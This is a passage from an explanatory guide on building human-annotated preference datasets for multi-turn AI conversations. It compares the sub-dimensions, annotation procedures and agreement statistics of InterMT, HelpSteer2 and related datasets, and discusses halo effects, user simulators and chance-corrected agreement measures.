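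For LaMDA, a dialogue model that Google described in 2022, groundedness meant the share of replies that authoritative outside sources could support, among replies that made claims about the world. Rashkin and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure, called "Attributable to Identified Sources", in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Annotators first check that they can understand a statement in its context, then ask whether it would be fair to say "According to this source", followed by the statement. The test measures support, not truth, so a reply that faithfully repeats an error in the source passes. *UltraFeedback* combines support and truth under truthfulness, which requires a model to be faithful both to factual knowledge and to the context it has been given.

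The second meaning comes from the study of human conversation. In "Grounding in Communication" (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how speakers build common ground, the set of things they take each other to have understood. What a speaker says joins the common ground only when the listener gives some sign of having understood it, such as a nod or a relevant answer. How clear that sign has to be depends on what the speakers are trying to do. Chen and colleagues cite the essay among the theories that guided their choice of opening questions, but none of InterMT's nine sub-dimensions measures common ground directly. Context awareness comes closest, but a model can remember everything said in a conversation and still have misunderstood some of it.

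Chen and colleagues use "intent grounding" in the third sense, staying with what the user originally wanted. They attribute the missing key steps mentioned earlier to models losing track of that intent. InterMT covers this kind of grounding mainly under crucial step recognition. Their benchmark for model judges uses the same sub-dimension to test whether a model can identify the user's underlying aim, usually from the opening question, and find the step that fulfils it.

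An invented conversation can show how annotators would label each sub-dimension. A user pastes in a train timetable and asks which train will get her to a wedding by three o'clock. The model recommends the 11:20, which arrives at 14:05. She writes that her sister is coming too and asks whether they can leave from her sister's station. The model assumes her sister's station is the next stop on the line and gives the departure time from there, 11:40. She then asks when the two of them should set off, and the model recommends gift shops near the church.

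| | Support from a source | Common ground | Original intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the annotator | Does the timetable show what the reply claims? | Have the user and the model established which station they mean? | Is the reply helping the user reach the wedding on time? |
| What the annotator needs to see | The reply and the timetable | The conversation so far and the user's next message | The opening message and any later change of plan |
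| What gets a label | Each factual claim | Each assumption the model acts on | Each reply, then the whole conversation |
| Label in the example | 11:20 and 11:40 both supported | Station assumed, never confirmed | Third reply off course |

If the form had only the item "grounding, 0 to 3", one annotator might have given the second reply a 3 because 11:40 is in the timetable, and another a 0 because the model guessed the station, even though they agreed on every fact in the conversation. Using separate names such as "source support", "shared understanding" and "user's goal" would prevent this with almost no extra work.

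Support is the easiest of the three to check, but the annotator must have the source and time to read it. Common ground is the hardest, because a transcript shows only the signs of understanding that the user gave. If the user had said nothing more about the station, an outsider couldn't tell whether the guess was right. Annotators could still label what the model did, such as whether it asked, guessed or ignored the ambiguity. For intent, annotators need a rule for changes of goal, because users often start with one goal and end with another, and the model should follow them. A workable rule is that annotators write down the goal after the first message and revise it only when the user changes it.

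### How other schemes divide quality

The main schemes each divide quality differently. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset from the same series as HelpSteer3, with human scores for 21,362 replies. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains human comparisons of pairs of replies. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built about 11,000 pairs of conversations to train MTDEval, a scoring model.

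| Dataset | What the judge sees | Judges | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterMT | Single replies and whole conversations | People | Four for turns, five for conversations |
| HelpSteer2 | Final reply, with any earlier turns | People | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | Four replies at a time | GPT-4 | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
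| MultiPref | Pairs of replies | People | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness |
| MTDEval training data | Pairs of whole conversations | Five language models | Accuracy, logicality, conversationality, relevance, personalisation, creativity, interactivity, emotionality, informativeness, safety |

Datasets can define sub-dimensions with similar names differently. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness is the "overall quality rating". In InterMT, it concerns whether the user ended up with a complete solution. UltraFeedback includes a helpfulness principle under which content should also be positive, interesting and engaging. Helpfulness scores are therefore not comparable across these datasets, even after rescaling.

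Coherence causes a similar problem. HelpSteer2 defines it as whether a reply is clear and self-consistent, and asks annotators to tick boxes for repetitions, changes of style and contradictions. But about 29% of its prompts are conversations, and Wang and colleagues had to clarify during annotation whether to consider earlier turns when rating coherence. InterMT avoids this by scoring text quality and contextual coherence separately.

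HelpSteer2 also scores replies on complexity and verbosity, but a higher score on either doesn't mean a better reply. Complexity runs from language a child could follow to language for experts, and verbosity runs from terse to long-winded. A reply that scores 4 for verbosity is just longer or more detailed than one that scores 1. Wang and colleagues argue that these scores are useful for training, because a reward model that learns to predict length separately is less likely to give a reply a higher quality score just for being longer. Adding them to a total quality score would wrongly count longer or more complex replies as better.

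The ten sub-dimensions of the MTDEval data cover more of what people value in conversation, such as emotional tone and creativity. However, the labels come from five language models, which compared each pair and chose "A", "B" or "Fair" (equal) for every sub-dimension and overall. The labels therefore aren't evidence that people would apply the definitions the same way. Tang and colleagues also had five human experts label a separate test set of 600 conversations on the same ten sub-dimensions.

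The scheme's ten sub-dimensions include no separate one for whether the assistant wrote what the user asked for, whereas *UltraFeedback* has one. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a poem about summer. Assistant A writes one in rhyme, while assistant B writes a short paragraph of prose. All five models preferred A overall but labelled the two conversations equal on accuracy and relevance. Creativity was the only sub-dimension on which all five favoured A, although B's most obvious fault was arguably that it hadn't written a poem.

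InterMT's five text sub-dimensions plus factual correctness would be a sensible starting point for a text-only dataset of goal-directed conversations. If users supply documents, it could also include a score for whether those documents support the responses. HelpSteer2 is a good model for safety, which its annotators mark as pass or fail. The builder should still test each sub-dimension on a small sample before paying for thousands of scores.

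### Testing a proposed sub-dimension

A sub-dimension belongs on the annotation form if annotators can score it from the text, its scores vary, and those scores add information the other scores don't provide.

#### Applying it from the text

Some definitions depend on information that isn't in the transcript. In the MTDEval scheme, creativity means going beyond "template-based or memorized content", but an annotator can't see what a model has memorised. Interactivity includes balancing the amount of information against the user's mental effort, which a third-party annotator can only guess. In contrast, an annotator who ticks HelpSteer2's box for contradictions can point to the two sentences that conflict.

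A builder can quickly test a definition by asking a few people to score 30 conversations and copy out the words that justify each score. If they can't find any words, or if they all choose different ones, the definition needs work. For some qualities, the evidence may lie outside the text. HelpSteer2, for example, lets annotators mark themselves as unsure about correctness when they can't verify a key fact.

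Emotionality may be harder to judge than accuracy. On Tang and colleagues' human-labelled test set, four leading models of early 2025 matched the human labels on 75% to 86% of pairs for accuracy but only 50% to 58% for emotionality. The models may just have been poor judges of emotion, so agreement between people, which a later section covers, is better evidence.

#### Checking that the scores vary

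A score that is nearly always the same can't help anyone choose between two replies, as the figures for HelpSteer2 show. The dataset rates five attributes from 0 to 4, and the standard deviation measures how widely each attribute's scores spread around their mean.

| Attribute | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | – |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
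| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Coherence scores are close to the maximum for the stronger models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that coherence is no longer a challenge for them. In the first HelpSteer dataset, where the replies came from a weaker model, coherence had a mean of 3.30 and a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. The pilot therefore has to use replies from the models that the dataset is meant to improve.

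InterMT may have the same difficulty with text quality. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to score text quality, it gave the same score as the human annotators about 83% of the time, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.17. They suspect that such models were guessing, which is possible, but guessing would match the annotators this often only if most of the human scores were the same. If annotators gave a 3 to 83% of the replies, a model that gave almost everything a 3 would match them about 83% of the time, even if it couldn't tell good writing from bad.

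A sub-dimension can be worth keeping even if its labels vary little. Nearly every reply in a sample may be safe, but a single unsafe one can matter more than all the others. For rare and serious faults, a yes-or-no flag takes less work than a scale. The builder can also add conversations on risky subjects to the pilot to see whether annotators notice these faults.

#### Checking that it adds something

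Correctness scores vary a great deal in HelpSteer2, but their correlation with helpfulness scores is 0.94. A linear relation accounts for about 88% to 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores, so the correctness score usually predicts the helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues suggest that once all replies are coherent, accuracy largely determines which ones are helpful.

The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness may exaggerate their overlap for someone who wants preference pairs. It was calculated across replies to many different prompts, and a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. The two replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a better measure for pairs is to subtract one reply's scores from the other's and calculate the correlation between the differences. If the more correct reply is often the less helpful one, the two scores together provide more information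 than the 0.94 correlation suggests.

A low correlation with the existing scores doesn't prove that a new sub-dimension is useful, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A better test is whether adding the new score to the existing ones improves predictions of annotators' overall preferences on conversations that weren't used to fit the formula.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of replies with a known winner, the helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 and the five-attribute model 92.4. The five-attribute model scored higher on the hardest chat comparisons, 85.5 to 84.2. Gaps this small suggest that the four extra attributes brought no overall gain in picking the better reply. They could still help a developer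 find out why a reply was bad, which RewardBench doesn't measure.

### Why scores rise and fall together

In InterMT, the correlation between image-text consistency and visual quality reached 0.81. Chen and colleagues think that people need a clear view of each medium before they can judge how text and picture fit together. They also found that helpfulness and completeness correlated strongly with context awareness and with image-text consistency over the whole conversation, and they conclude from this that long conversations depend on coherence.

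These explanations are plausible, but a correlation can't establish them. One quality may depend on the other. If a picture is so distorted that nobody can recognise the sofa in it, it can't match a text about a grey sofa. The two could also have a common cause, since a good image generator is likely to produce pictures that both look natural and show what the text describes.

Another possibility is the *halo effect*, in which one general impression influences every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a subordinate highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the others. An InterMT annotator who finds a picture beautiful may overlook that the sofa is the wrong colour. The order of work could strengthen the effect, because annotators scored the individual turns first, then used those scores to rate the whole conversation.

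Overlapping definitions can also create a correlation between sub-dimensions, even without any psychological effect in the annotators. The museum mistake in the travel plan lowered the scores for both helpfulness and context awareness, because both anchors cover it. So some of the correlation Chen and colleagues found between these two may come from the wording of the guidelines.

If the sub-dimensions really depend on each other, their scores are accurate but partly redundant. If the scores reflect a halo effect, annotators have recorded one overall impression several times, and the separate scores can't show where a fault lies. If the definitions overlap, the dataset builder can rewrite them so that each fault counts under only one sub-dimension, or accept the double counting and adjust for it when weighting the scores.

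A dataset builder can look for a halo effect by having some annotators score both a picture's visual quality and its consistency with the text, while others score only one. Suppose the correlation between the two scores is 0.81 when the same person gives both and 0.50 when different people give them. The difference must come from the individual annotators, through a halo effect or a general habit of scoring high or low. Some of the remaining 0.50 could still be a halo effect if all the annotators find the same picture beautiful and rate its consistency higher as a result.

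Controlled edits can show whether a halo effect is influencing the scores. The researcher takes a picture of a grey sofa with an accurate description and makes a copy, changing only the text to describe a red sofa. Different annotators score the two versions. The consistency score should fall, but the visual quality score should stay the same because the picture hasn't changed. If the visual quality score also falls, the cause is a halo effect. Blurring the picture and leaving the text alone is a less conclusive test, because annotators may genuinely have trouble seeing whether a blurred picture matches the text.

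The method works for text too. A researcher can add spelling mistakes to one of two copies of a conversation. The mistakes should lower only the text quality score, since they have no bearing on whether the model remembered the user's request. If the context awareness score also falls, the researcher can assign the two scores to different annotators, or ask the same annotators to score one quality for the whole batch before starting on the next.

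## Collecting the scores and preferences

Once the sub-dimensions are defined, a dataset builder needs conversations, people to score them, and an order for the work. InterMT is a useful example because Chen and colleagues describe the whole procedure, from the first question to the final audit.

The dataset's opening questions, called seed questions, were selected from about 100,000 examples of text with images. GPT-4o judged whether each question was likely to draw a follow-up, and why. A question could qualify because it was vague, because the task had several steps, or because the user would need to check that a picture matched the text. This filter makes sense for a multi-turn dataset, but it probably makes vague and complicated requests more common than they are among real users' questions.

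### Growing and pruning the conversations

Models then expanded each seed question into one of the branching trees described earlier. In every round, models playing the user proposed ten follow-up questions, and the system removed malformed questions and near-duplicates, then chose which of the rest to keep. Models playing the assistant wrote at least ten answers to each remaining question, and the system again kept only a few.

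Suppose the system keeps two questions per round and three replies to each. One round gives 2 × 3 = 6 paths through the tree, and each path is a conversation. In the next round every path splits into six, which gives 36 conversations.

The 36 conversations contain 42 different follow-up replies, 6 from the first round and 36 from the second, because each first-round reply appears in six conversations. Annotators need to score a shared reply only once, but a false statement in that reply affects all six of its conversations, so the 36 conversations provide less information than 36 unrelated ones would.

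There are 630 ways to pair these conversations, and some pairs are more informative than others:

| Where the two conversations first differ | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The first follow-up question | 324 |
| The reply to the first follow-up question | 216 |
| The second follow-up question | 54 |
| The reply to the second follow-up question | 36 |

If two conversations differ only in the last reply, a preference between them is also a preference between those replies. When they differ from the first follow-up question onward, one assistant may have done better because the simulated user asked it something easier. About 6% of randomly drawn pairs would differ only in the last reply, so it is better to choose the pairs deliberately.

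To prune the trees before annotation, Chen and colleagues removed paths with irrelevant pictures or follow-up questions that strayed too far from the subject. They also used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to check that replies were consistent with earlier turns. Each seed question had produced at least eight conversations, of which about 3.4 remained on average.

Pruning spares annotators from reading nonsense, but it can also remove faults that the dataset should record. A reward model learns to penalise contradictions from pairs in which one reply contradicts an earlier turn, and a strict consistency filter leaves few of those. The filter may also remove abrupt changes of subject, which real users sometimes make. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the models that wrote the conversations, so the filter may have favoured their own style. A dataset builder can check for these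 problems by also sending annotators a random sample of the pruned branches.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Chen and colleagues instructed the models playing the user to simulate "a curious and thoughtful human". In each turn, these models could react emotionally, ask for more, challenge the answer, move to the next step of a task or end the conversation. Many real users, by contrast, are in a hurry and put little thought into phrasing their requests.

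Recent studies have measured how text-only simulators differ from real users. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a language model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The simulated messages were polite and fully formed, and searches based on them almost never found the passages that real users' searches found.

In customer service, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteer details that real ones leave out. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and the order date, while a real one asks for help with a return "under Sarah". The simulated customers also kept cooperating when the agent made mistakes, and they never showed real frustration. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

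These figures don't apply directly to InterMT, which used different instructions and included images, but the same habits would distort preference labels. If a simulated user has already supplied every detail, annotators will mark down a clarifying question as a wasted turn, even though a real user might have left out details the model needed to ask about. If simulated users rarely complain about mistakes, the dataset will contain few examples of a model recovering from one.

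*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging the realism of simulated dialogues one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many of them. For example, an annotator could reasonably find one patient, polite user believable without noticing that a thousand in a row behave the same way. The paper therefore compares simulated users with real ones on the same tasks, using about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains. A builder could do a smaller version by collecting a few hundred real conversations and comparing them with simulated ones on message length, how often users correct the model, and how often they give up.

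Using several simulators may help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 of them on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap from real users. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing it. InterMT also drew its simulated users from several models, although they shared the same instructions. Developers were already using simulators to write multi-turn training data when *SimulatorArena* (2025) reported that no benchmark had systematically tested whether simulators were good proxies for human evaluation. For now, it would be prudent to include some conversations with real users in any dataset meant for a public chatbot.

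### Scoring turns before conversations

Thirty full-time workers experienced in annotating text and images scored InterMT's conversations. AIJet Data, an annotation company, managed the team. The workers earned an estimated average of $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, compared with Beijing's minimum wage of $3.66. A small permanent team can learn to apply the guidelines consistently, and InterMT's handbook helped by explaining how to handle disputed cases. But thirty people can't represent the range of tastes that Kirk and colleagues found among 1,500 participants.

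The annotators worked on two conversations at a time. They scored each turn and decided which conversation had the better turn. They then used these annotations to score each complete conversation, and finally decided which conversation was better overall.

This order makes annotators read closely. Someone who gives only a conversation score can skim to the end, while someone who scores every turn is more likely to notice, for example, that the reply at turn 4 contradicts turn 2. But the conversation score is then not independent of the turn scores, which was also true in Amazon's study of Alexa conversations. We therefore can't use InterMT's data to measure how well turn scores predict the conversation score of someone who hasn't scored any turns.

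Reversing the order can make turn labels reflect hindsight as well as the quality of the reply. In the earlier dinner example, an annotator who has read to the end knows that assistant A never produced a menu, and may mark down turn 2 for a failure that nobody could have predicted at that point. A cheaper alternative to using separate annotators for the two levels is to keep InterMT's order for most of the dataset and have a second person give only a conversation score for perhaps a tenth of it.

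#### Preferences based on the scores

Chen and colleagues describe ranking the turns and conversations as a separate step after scoring, but they also say that annotators based their preferences on aggregated scores. Either way, the preferences can't serve as an independent check on the scores. If an annotator prefers the conversation they scored higher, that may only mean that they were consistent.

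The rule for aggregating the scores also matters, and Chen and colleagues don't give one. Suppose annotators simply add up the five conversation-level scores:

| Sub-dimension | Conversation X | Conversation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 3 | 2 |
| Helpfulness and completeness | 1 | 3 |
| Crucial step recognition | 2 | 2 |
| Image-text consistency | 3 | 2 |
| Style coherence | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |

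X has the higher total, although its helpfulness score of 1 means a serious failure. Most users would probably prefer Y, which gave them everything they asked for. Asking annotators for an overall preference before showing them any totals would reveal how often their preferences and the totals disagree.

### Withdrawing items and reviewing the work

InterMT's annotators could click a button to withdraw an item. The guidelines list ungradable questions, including highly subjective tasks (such as creative writing), subjects beyond the annotator's knowledge (such as advanced coding or finance), and pairs of nearly identical answers. Under the guidelines, a question is also invalid if it is incomplete, lacks necessary context or contains a factual error.

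Some of these rules are useful, since nobody can judge a summary of a document that the user forgot to attach. But others remove cases where a preference label would be valuable. Creative writing is one of InterMT's task categories, and people prefer some poems to others. Advanced coding questions need a more expert annotator, and removing them leaves the dataset weakest where a model's mistakes are hardest to spot. Questions based on a false premise are common in real use, and Wang and colleagues instead required annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference to prefer the reply that challenged the premise.

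The withdrawal guidelines also define incorrect answers, such as those with dead links or false facts, but leave unclear whether annotators should withdraw them or score them low. A builder should specify the low score, because false answers are useful as the rejected answer in a preference pair. Recording the reason for every withdrawal also helps. If annotators withdraw 15% of coding questions but only 2% of cooking questions, the builder knows to hire coding specialists.

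After the annotators finished scoring, a professional quality control team reviewed all the annotations and sent back those with low consistency to be redone. Chen and colleagues then audited 20% of the data themselves. An audit of this size is better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If an annotator misunderstands a rule and gets ten labels wrong, a random 20% sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one. But if 5% of all labels are wrong because of unrelated slips, correcting every slip in the sample still leaves about 4% of all labels wrong.

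Redoing inconsistent items can hide real disagreement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are subjective and say the review was mainly meant to reduce noise. But two careful people can disagree about whether an omission is minor, and if the item goes back until they agree, the dataset will show a consensus that didn't exist. Annotators may also learn to give whichever score is least likely to be sent back. Keeping the original scores alongside the revised ones would let later users see which items people disagreed about.

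### Written reasons and corrections

For some of the work, InterMT's annotators wrote *language feedback* to accompany their scores. It has three parts, which we can illustrate with the earlier travel plan, where the model put the rejected museum back into the final list:

- **Reason**, which explains the score: "Context awareness is 1 because the list includes the museum, which the user turned down."
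- **Critique**, which describes strengths and weaknesses: "The list is tidy and avoids stairs, but it ignores the change the user made in her second message."
- **Refinement**, which suggests an improvement: "Replace the museum with the botanical garden and give the garden's opening hours."

Feedback like this helps a reviewer see why two annotators disagree. If one gave a 3 and wrote that the model remembered everything, she probably missed the museum, and someone can correct the score. If she wrote that one forgotten detail shouldn't count for much, the anchor needs clarifying. Chen and colleagues also report higher agreement with language feedback, which the next section examines.

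In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to justify each preference in a free-text box and gave them little guidance on how to write the justification. These averaged about four sentences, and nearly all of them discussed both replies. But in 7.6% of them, the annotator never stated which reply was better, and sometimes claimed that the two were equal, which the form didn't allow. The researchers excluded this 7.6%. Separate boxes for the reason, critique and refinement would prevent some of these problems, but annotators would have to write more.

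Annotators' written reasons don't record everything that influenced them. When Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the justifications, only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance, which may be right. But the guidelines also told annotators which qualities to put first, so someone swayed by a friendly tone had good reason to write about accuracy instead.

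### Ratings and direct comparisons of the same replies

Annotators rate a reply by matching it to a written description of each score, whereas in a direct comparison they judge it against another reply. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness score of 3 means the reply is mostly helpful but has some room for improvement. Two replies can both fit that description even when one is clearly better.

Wang and colleagues collected scores and preferences for the same replies. Each annotator saw a prompt with two replies and rated both from 0 to 4 on HelpSteer2's five attributes. The annotator then said whether one reply was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which the researchers recorded as a number from −3 to 3. The researchers didn't offer a tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences.

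Annotators could also declare both replies invalid. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One reply says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. A forced choice would produce a preference pair with a wrong answer marked as chosen. Unlike a preference alone, ratings would show that both replies were bad.

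The guidelines ranked four criteria in order of importance: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. If two replies were otherwise equal, annotators had to prefer the shorter one. With a priority order like this, better style can't make up for following instructions less well, as it can when scores are added up. Conversation Y in the example above would therefore beat X, because Y did what the user asked.

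The ratings and preferences mostly agreed. The difference between the two replies' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference. But when the helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still preferred one reply overall in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can capture finer distinctions than ratings. They also cite survey research from 2000 in which people gave more differentiated answers when they ranked items than when they rated them.

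The same people gave the ratings and then the preferences, so the 0.90 may partly reflect a wish to be consistent, as in InterMT. If annotators followed the rule about length, some preferences between equally rated replies record only which reply was shorter, and a reward model trained on them could learn that shorter is better. Dataset builders who force a choice should therefore let annotators mark it as a tie-break.

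The order of the replies may have mattered too. Annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The helpfulness ratings showed almost the same lean, even though annotators rated the replies separately. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or that annotators favoured the reply they read last. Showing each pair in both orders, to different people, would have shown whether order mattered.

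Three to five people usually judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three closest judgements and rounded the result. They dropped pairs where those three judgements were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of the tasks. For example, they would drop a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. These exclusions make the remaining labels more reliable but, like InterMT's withdrawal rules, remove many of the hardest pairs to judge.

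For single replies, collecting both ratings and preferences seems worthwhile, since annotators have to read both replies anyway. This may not hold for whole conversations, because an annotator comparing two ten-turn conversations has far more to remember. HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't test this, because its annotators judged only single replies, even when the prompt included earlier turns.

### Pilot tests

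Chen and colleagues report no test of how their scoring order affected the labels. A builder can run a few inexpensive tests before starting the main work:

| Test | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed scoring order | Half the annotators score the turns first, and half score the conversation first | The two groups give different scores or prefer different conversations |
| Reversed display order | Half the annotators see each pair with the positions swapped | The same reply or conversation wins more often in one position |
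| Blind conversation scoring | New annotators give only a conversation score, without seeing any turn scores | They give low scores to many conversations that the original annotators rated highly |
| Repeated items | Annotators judge some items again a week or two later, without being told | They often change their own scores or preferences |

A pilot of 200 pairs is enough to reveal a large display-order effect but not a small one. At that size, chance alone can easily move a 50% win rate by three or four points, which is about the size of the lean towards the second reply in HelpSteer2-Preference. Randomising the display order throughout the main collection is therefore safest, whatever the pilot results.

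Repeated items help show what to fix. If annotators often contradict their own earlier scores, the anchor is probably too vague or the conversation too long to judge in one sitting. If they repeat their own scores reliably but differ from each other, they are applying different standards, and the builder has to decide whether to train them towards one standard or keep the differences in the data.

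## Measuring agreement between annotators

Scores and preferences are useful only if they depend more on the conversation than on the annotator. To check this, researchers give the same items to several annotators and compare the labels. The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. With three or more annotators, researchers can average it over all pairs.

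Percent agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each call 90% of replies good, they will agree on most replies even if neither has read a word. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the annotators agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

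Suppose two annotators label the same two sets of 100 replies as good or bad and agree on 90 replies in each set. Each annotator calls 90 replies good in the first set and 50 in the second.

| | Mostly good replies | Evenly mixed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 85 | 45 |
| Both say bad | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement (Po) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
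| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

For the first set, the chance that both annotators say good is 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance that both say bad is 0.1 × 0.1, so Pe is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. For the second set, Pe is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

The difference matters for finding bad replies. In the first set, 15 replies got a "bad" label from at least one annotator, but only 5 got it from both. In the second set, the figures are 55 and 45.

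Kappa has a drawback too, because it depends on the sample as well as on the annotators. The same two careful annotators can get a lower kappa just because a new batch contains fewer bad replies. Dataset builders who publish a kappa should therefore also publish how often annotators used each label.

### Scales and larger groups of annotators

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for ratings on a scale, because scores of 2 and 3 are closer to agreement than scores of 0 and 3. *Weighted kappa* counts larger gaps more heavily. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. The common quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the gap, so 0 against 3 counts nine times as much as 2 against 3.

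Suppose two annotators score 100 replies from 0 to 3, each use every score 25 times, and disagree on 20 replies. Plain kappa is 0.73 however far apart the differing scores are. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.92 if all 20 pairs differ by one point and 0.28 if they all differ by three.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between labels for the same item. Chance disagreement is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of who gave them. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items, and researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For the mostly good replies in the table, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

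### InterMT's agreement figures

Chen and colleagues report agreement for InterMT as percentages. For three of the nine sub-dimensions, they also report the percentage agreement for scores that came with language feedback, the annotators' written reasons and criticisms.

| Level | Sub-dimension | Without feedback (%) | With feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Context awareness | 82.1 ± 2.0 | – |
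| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | 81.4 ± 2.8 | – |
| Conversation | Crucial step recognition | 83.7 ± 3.5 | 88.3 ± 1.3 |
| Conversation | Image-text consistency | 80.6 ± 2.3 | – |
| Conversation | Style coherence | 83.2 ± 2.5 | – |
| Turn | Image-text consistency | 82.8 ± 3.1 | 87.2 ± 1.5 |
| Turn | Visual quality | 84.1 ± 2.7 | 85.8 ± 1.6 |
| Turn | Contextual coherence | 85.9 ± 2.6 | – |
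| Turn | Text quality | 86.3 ± 3.0 | – |

Without feedback, agreement averages 82.2% across the conversation-level sub-dimensions and 84.8% across the turn-level ones. Part of this gap could come from the two levels having different sub-dimensions. But image-text consistency appears at both, and agreement on it is 2.2 points higher for turns. Agreement on contextual coherence is 3.8 points higher than on context awareness, its nearest conversation-level counterpart. Single turns therefore seem slightly easier to agree on, although the gaps are about as large as the margins in the table, and Chen and colleagues don't explain those margins.

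All nine figures are high, but they are not corrected for chance. The 86.3% agreement on text quality could correspond to very different kappas. If annotators used all four scores equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa 0.82. If they gave 85% of replies a 3 and the rest a 2, chance agreement would be 74.5% and kappa 0.46. The second case may be closer to the truth, since most text quality scores appear to have been the same.

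The default score of 3 for conversations with a single picture is a further problem for style coherence, because annotators who know the rule will agree on all of these conversations. If half the conversations got the default, an overall agreement of 83.2% would mean only about 66% agreement on the conversations where annotators had to compare pictures.

Quality control may also have raised the agreement figures. Annotators redid inconsistent items, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they measured agreement before or after this. Agreement measured afterward would partly reflect how well the review worked, so a dataset builder who wants to know how clear the guidelines are needs the figure from before any review. Chen and colleagues also don't name the agreement formula or the number of annotators per item.

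InterMT also can't show whether splitting quality into nine sub-dimensions raised or lowered agreement, because the study had no control group of annotators who gave the same conversations a single overall score.

In Chen and colleagues' table, agreement between annotators is higher with language feedback by 4.6 percentage points for crucial step recognition, 4.4 for turn-level image-text consistency and 1.7 for visual quality. These gains are smaller than the 5 to 10 points they claim, but the first two are still substantial, since they mean roughly a quarter fewer disagreements. However, feedback was collected for only some of the work, and if those items were easier or the annotators more experienced, agreement would have been higher anyway. A builder could test the effect by randomly choosing which items need written feedback.

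### High agreement with low correlation

Gemini 2.0 Flash's text quality scores, as described earlier, often matched the human scores but had little correlation with them. Chen and colleagues' results show the same mismatch for other models and sub-dimensions. These are the figures for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, when it gave scores without reasons:

| Sub-dimension | Same score as humans | Correlation with human scores |
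|---|---|---|
| Contextual coherence (turn) | 78.5% | 0.24 |
| Text quality (turn) | 79.1% | 0.27 |
| Visual quality (turn) | 62.6% | 0.10 |
| Image-text consistency (turn) | 39.2% | 0.26 |
| Style coherence (conversation) | 68.1% | 0.05 |

On contextual coherence, GPT-4.1 gave the same score as humans nearly four times out of five, yet its scores did little to predict which replies people found more coherent. An invented example shows how this can happen. People give 80 replies a 3 and 20 replies a 1. A model gives a 1 to four of those 20 replies and to four of the other 80, and a 3 to the rest. It matches the human score on 80 of the 100 replies but misses 16 of the 20 that people scored 1, and the correlation between its scores and the human scores is only 0.22.

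Something like this probably happened with style coherence. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were each tested with and without written reasons, and in all four tests the model matched the human score in exactly 68.1% of cases. Separate judgements would be unlikely to produce the same figure four times. More likely, both models gave almost every conversation the same score, and about 68% of the human scores had that value.

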